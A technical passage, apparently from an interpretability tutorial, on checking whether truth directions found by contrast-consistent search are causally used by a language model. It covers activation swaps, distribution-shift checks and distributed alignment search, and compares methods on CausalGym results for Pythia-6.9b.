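Swaps between statements, such as those about Chicago and Toronto, keep the component along the direction within its natural range, but the investigator should also check the whole activation after the swap. In the two-coordinate example, the swap produced a second coordinate of 1, when its natural value is always 0. In a real model, the investigator can measure how many standard deviations the new activation lies from the average along each principal component. If a component normally has a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of 1 is 20 standard deviations, which suggests that the intervention has activated a dormant direction. This check requires only ordinary, unlabeled activations.

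Splitting a direction into connected and disconnected parts is harder in the residual stream. In GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that all later components ignore. An investigator who doesn't know which heads matter could approximate the connected part by keeping only the part of the CCS direction that lies in the span of Shafran and Geva's high-capacity directions, then rescale it to length one and repeat the swaps. The connected part should also still separate true from false statements. In the two-coordinate example, the connected part is $(0, 1)$, which does not separate them.

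The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is an example of a convincing positive result. It separated the two orders of names, and 91% of its length lay in the dimensions that the three name-copying heads can use. Its cosine with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive was 0.78. Makelov and colleagues confirmed that the earlier heads known to produce the name-order signal write to this direction.

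A direction the model uses should also have graded effects. Suppose one extra unit along the direction goes with a rise of 1.5 in the log-odds among unmodified statements. An intervention of one unit should usually raise the log-odds by 1.5 or less, since other features that vary with the direction may account for part of the natural difference, and a rise of 5 would be suspicious. An intervention of half a unit should have a smaller effect, and the investigator can predict its approximate size in advance.

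Finally, intervening on the direction should affect behaviour that was not used to find it. If the intervention changes the model's TRUE/FALSE labels, a further test could check whether it also changes the decision to take an umbrella in Herrmann and Levinstein's example. An intervention that only made the word TRUE more likely would not affect that decision.

### What DAS adds and what it costs

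DAS begins with a random unit vector $a$ and many pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. It replaces the base activation $h_b$ with

$$h_b + \big(a^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)\,a$$

and runs the later layers. It then adjusts $a$ to minimise $-\log P(y_s)$, where $y_s$ is the answer that belongs to the source, averaged over the pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the base is the sentence about Chicago and the source is the one about Toronto, the target is TRUE.

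DAS needs a behaviour that depends on the concept, and it needs the correct output after each swap as a target. An unsupervised project may not have these targets, because CCS needs only contrast pairs. Using the model's own answers as targets avoids labels, but DAS then finds what controls those answers, including the false ones. Pseudo-labels from CCS could also be targets, but success with them would be weak confirmation, because DAS can often make a model produce arbitrary outputs.

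Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured this problem. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, such as continuing "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They fitted each method to 400 examples per task and tested interchange interventions on 100 others. The effect is the change in log-odds between the two continuations, taken at the best part of the sentence in each layer and averaged over layers. Selectivity subtracts the effect on a control task with arbitrary labels, so it can exceed the original effect if the control effect is negative. These are the results for Pythia-6.9b, the largest model tested:

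| Method | Uses labels or target outputs | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Yes | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | Yes | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| K-means | No | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Top principal component | No | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Fisher discriminant | Yes | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | No | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but the linear probe and the mean difference are more selective. The unsupervised directions have a little over half the effect of the linear probe and far more than a random direction. The Fisher discriminant, which cancels noise, has almost no effect. Because there were only 400 examples, large weights on low-variance directions may also have reduced its effect. Arora and colleagues did not test CCS, and they applied principal component analysis to single activations rather than to differences within pairs.

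The published figures are probably too low for some of the methods. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code exchanges the token positions of the base and source inputs, which matters for 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this error, the probes and the mean difference had nearly as large an effect as the whole-vector swap on those tasks. K-means and the top principal component still had little effect on most of them, and DAS still had a larger effect than every other method.

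A practical compromise is to train DAS on settled facts and compare its direction with the one CCS finds at the same site. Close agreement, as in the birth-year experiment, is informative because CCS never uses the model's output. Moderate agreement is harder to interpret because, with the usual loss, DAS tends towards the direction halfway between the natural change in the activations and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. If these are 79.7° apart, the DAS direction has a cosine of only 0.77 with the natural change, even if that change is exactly what the model uses. The investigator should therefore also compare the effect of each direction with that of the whole-vector swap, on statements that neither method used for training.
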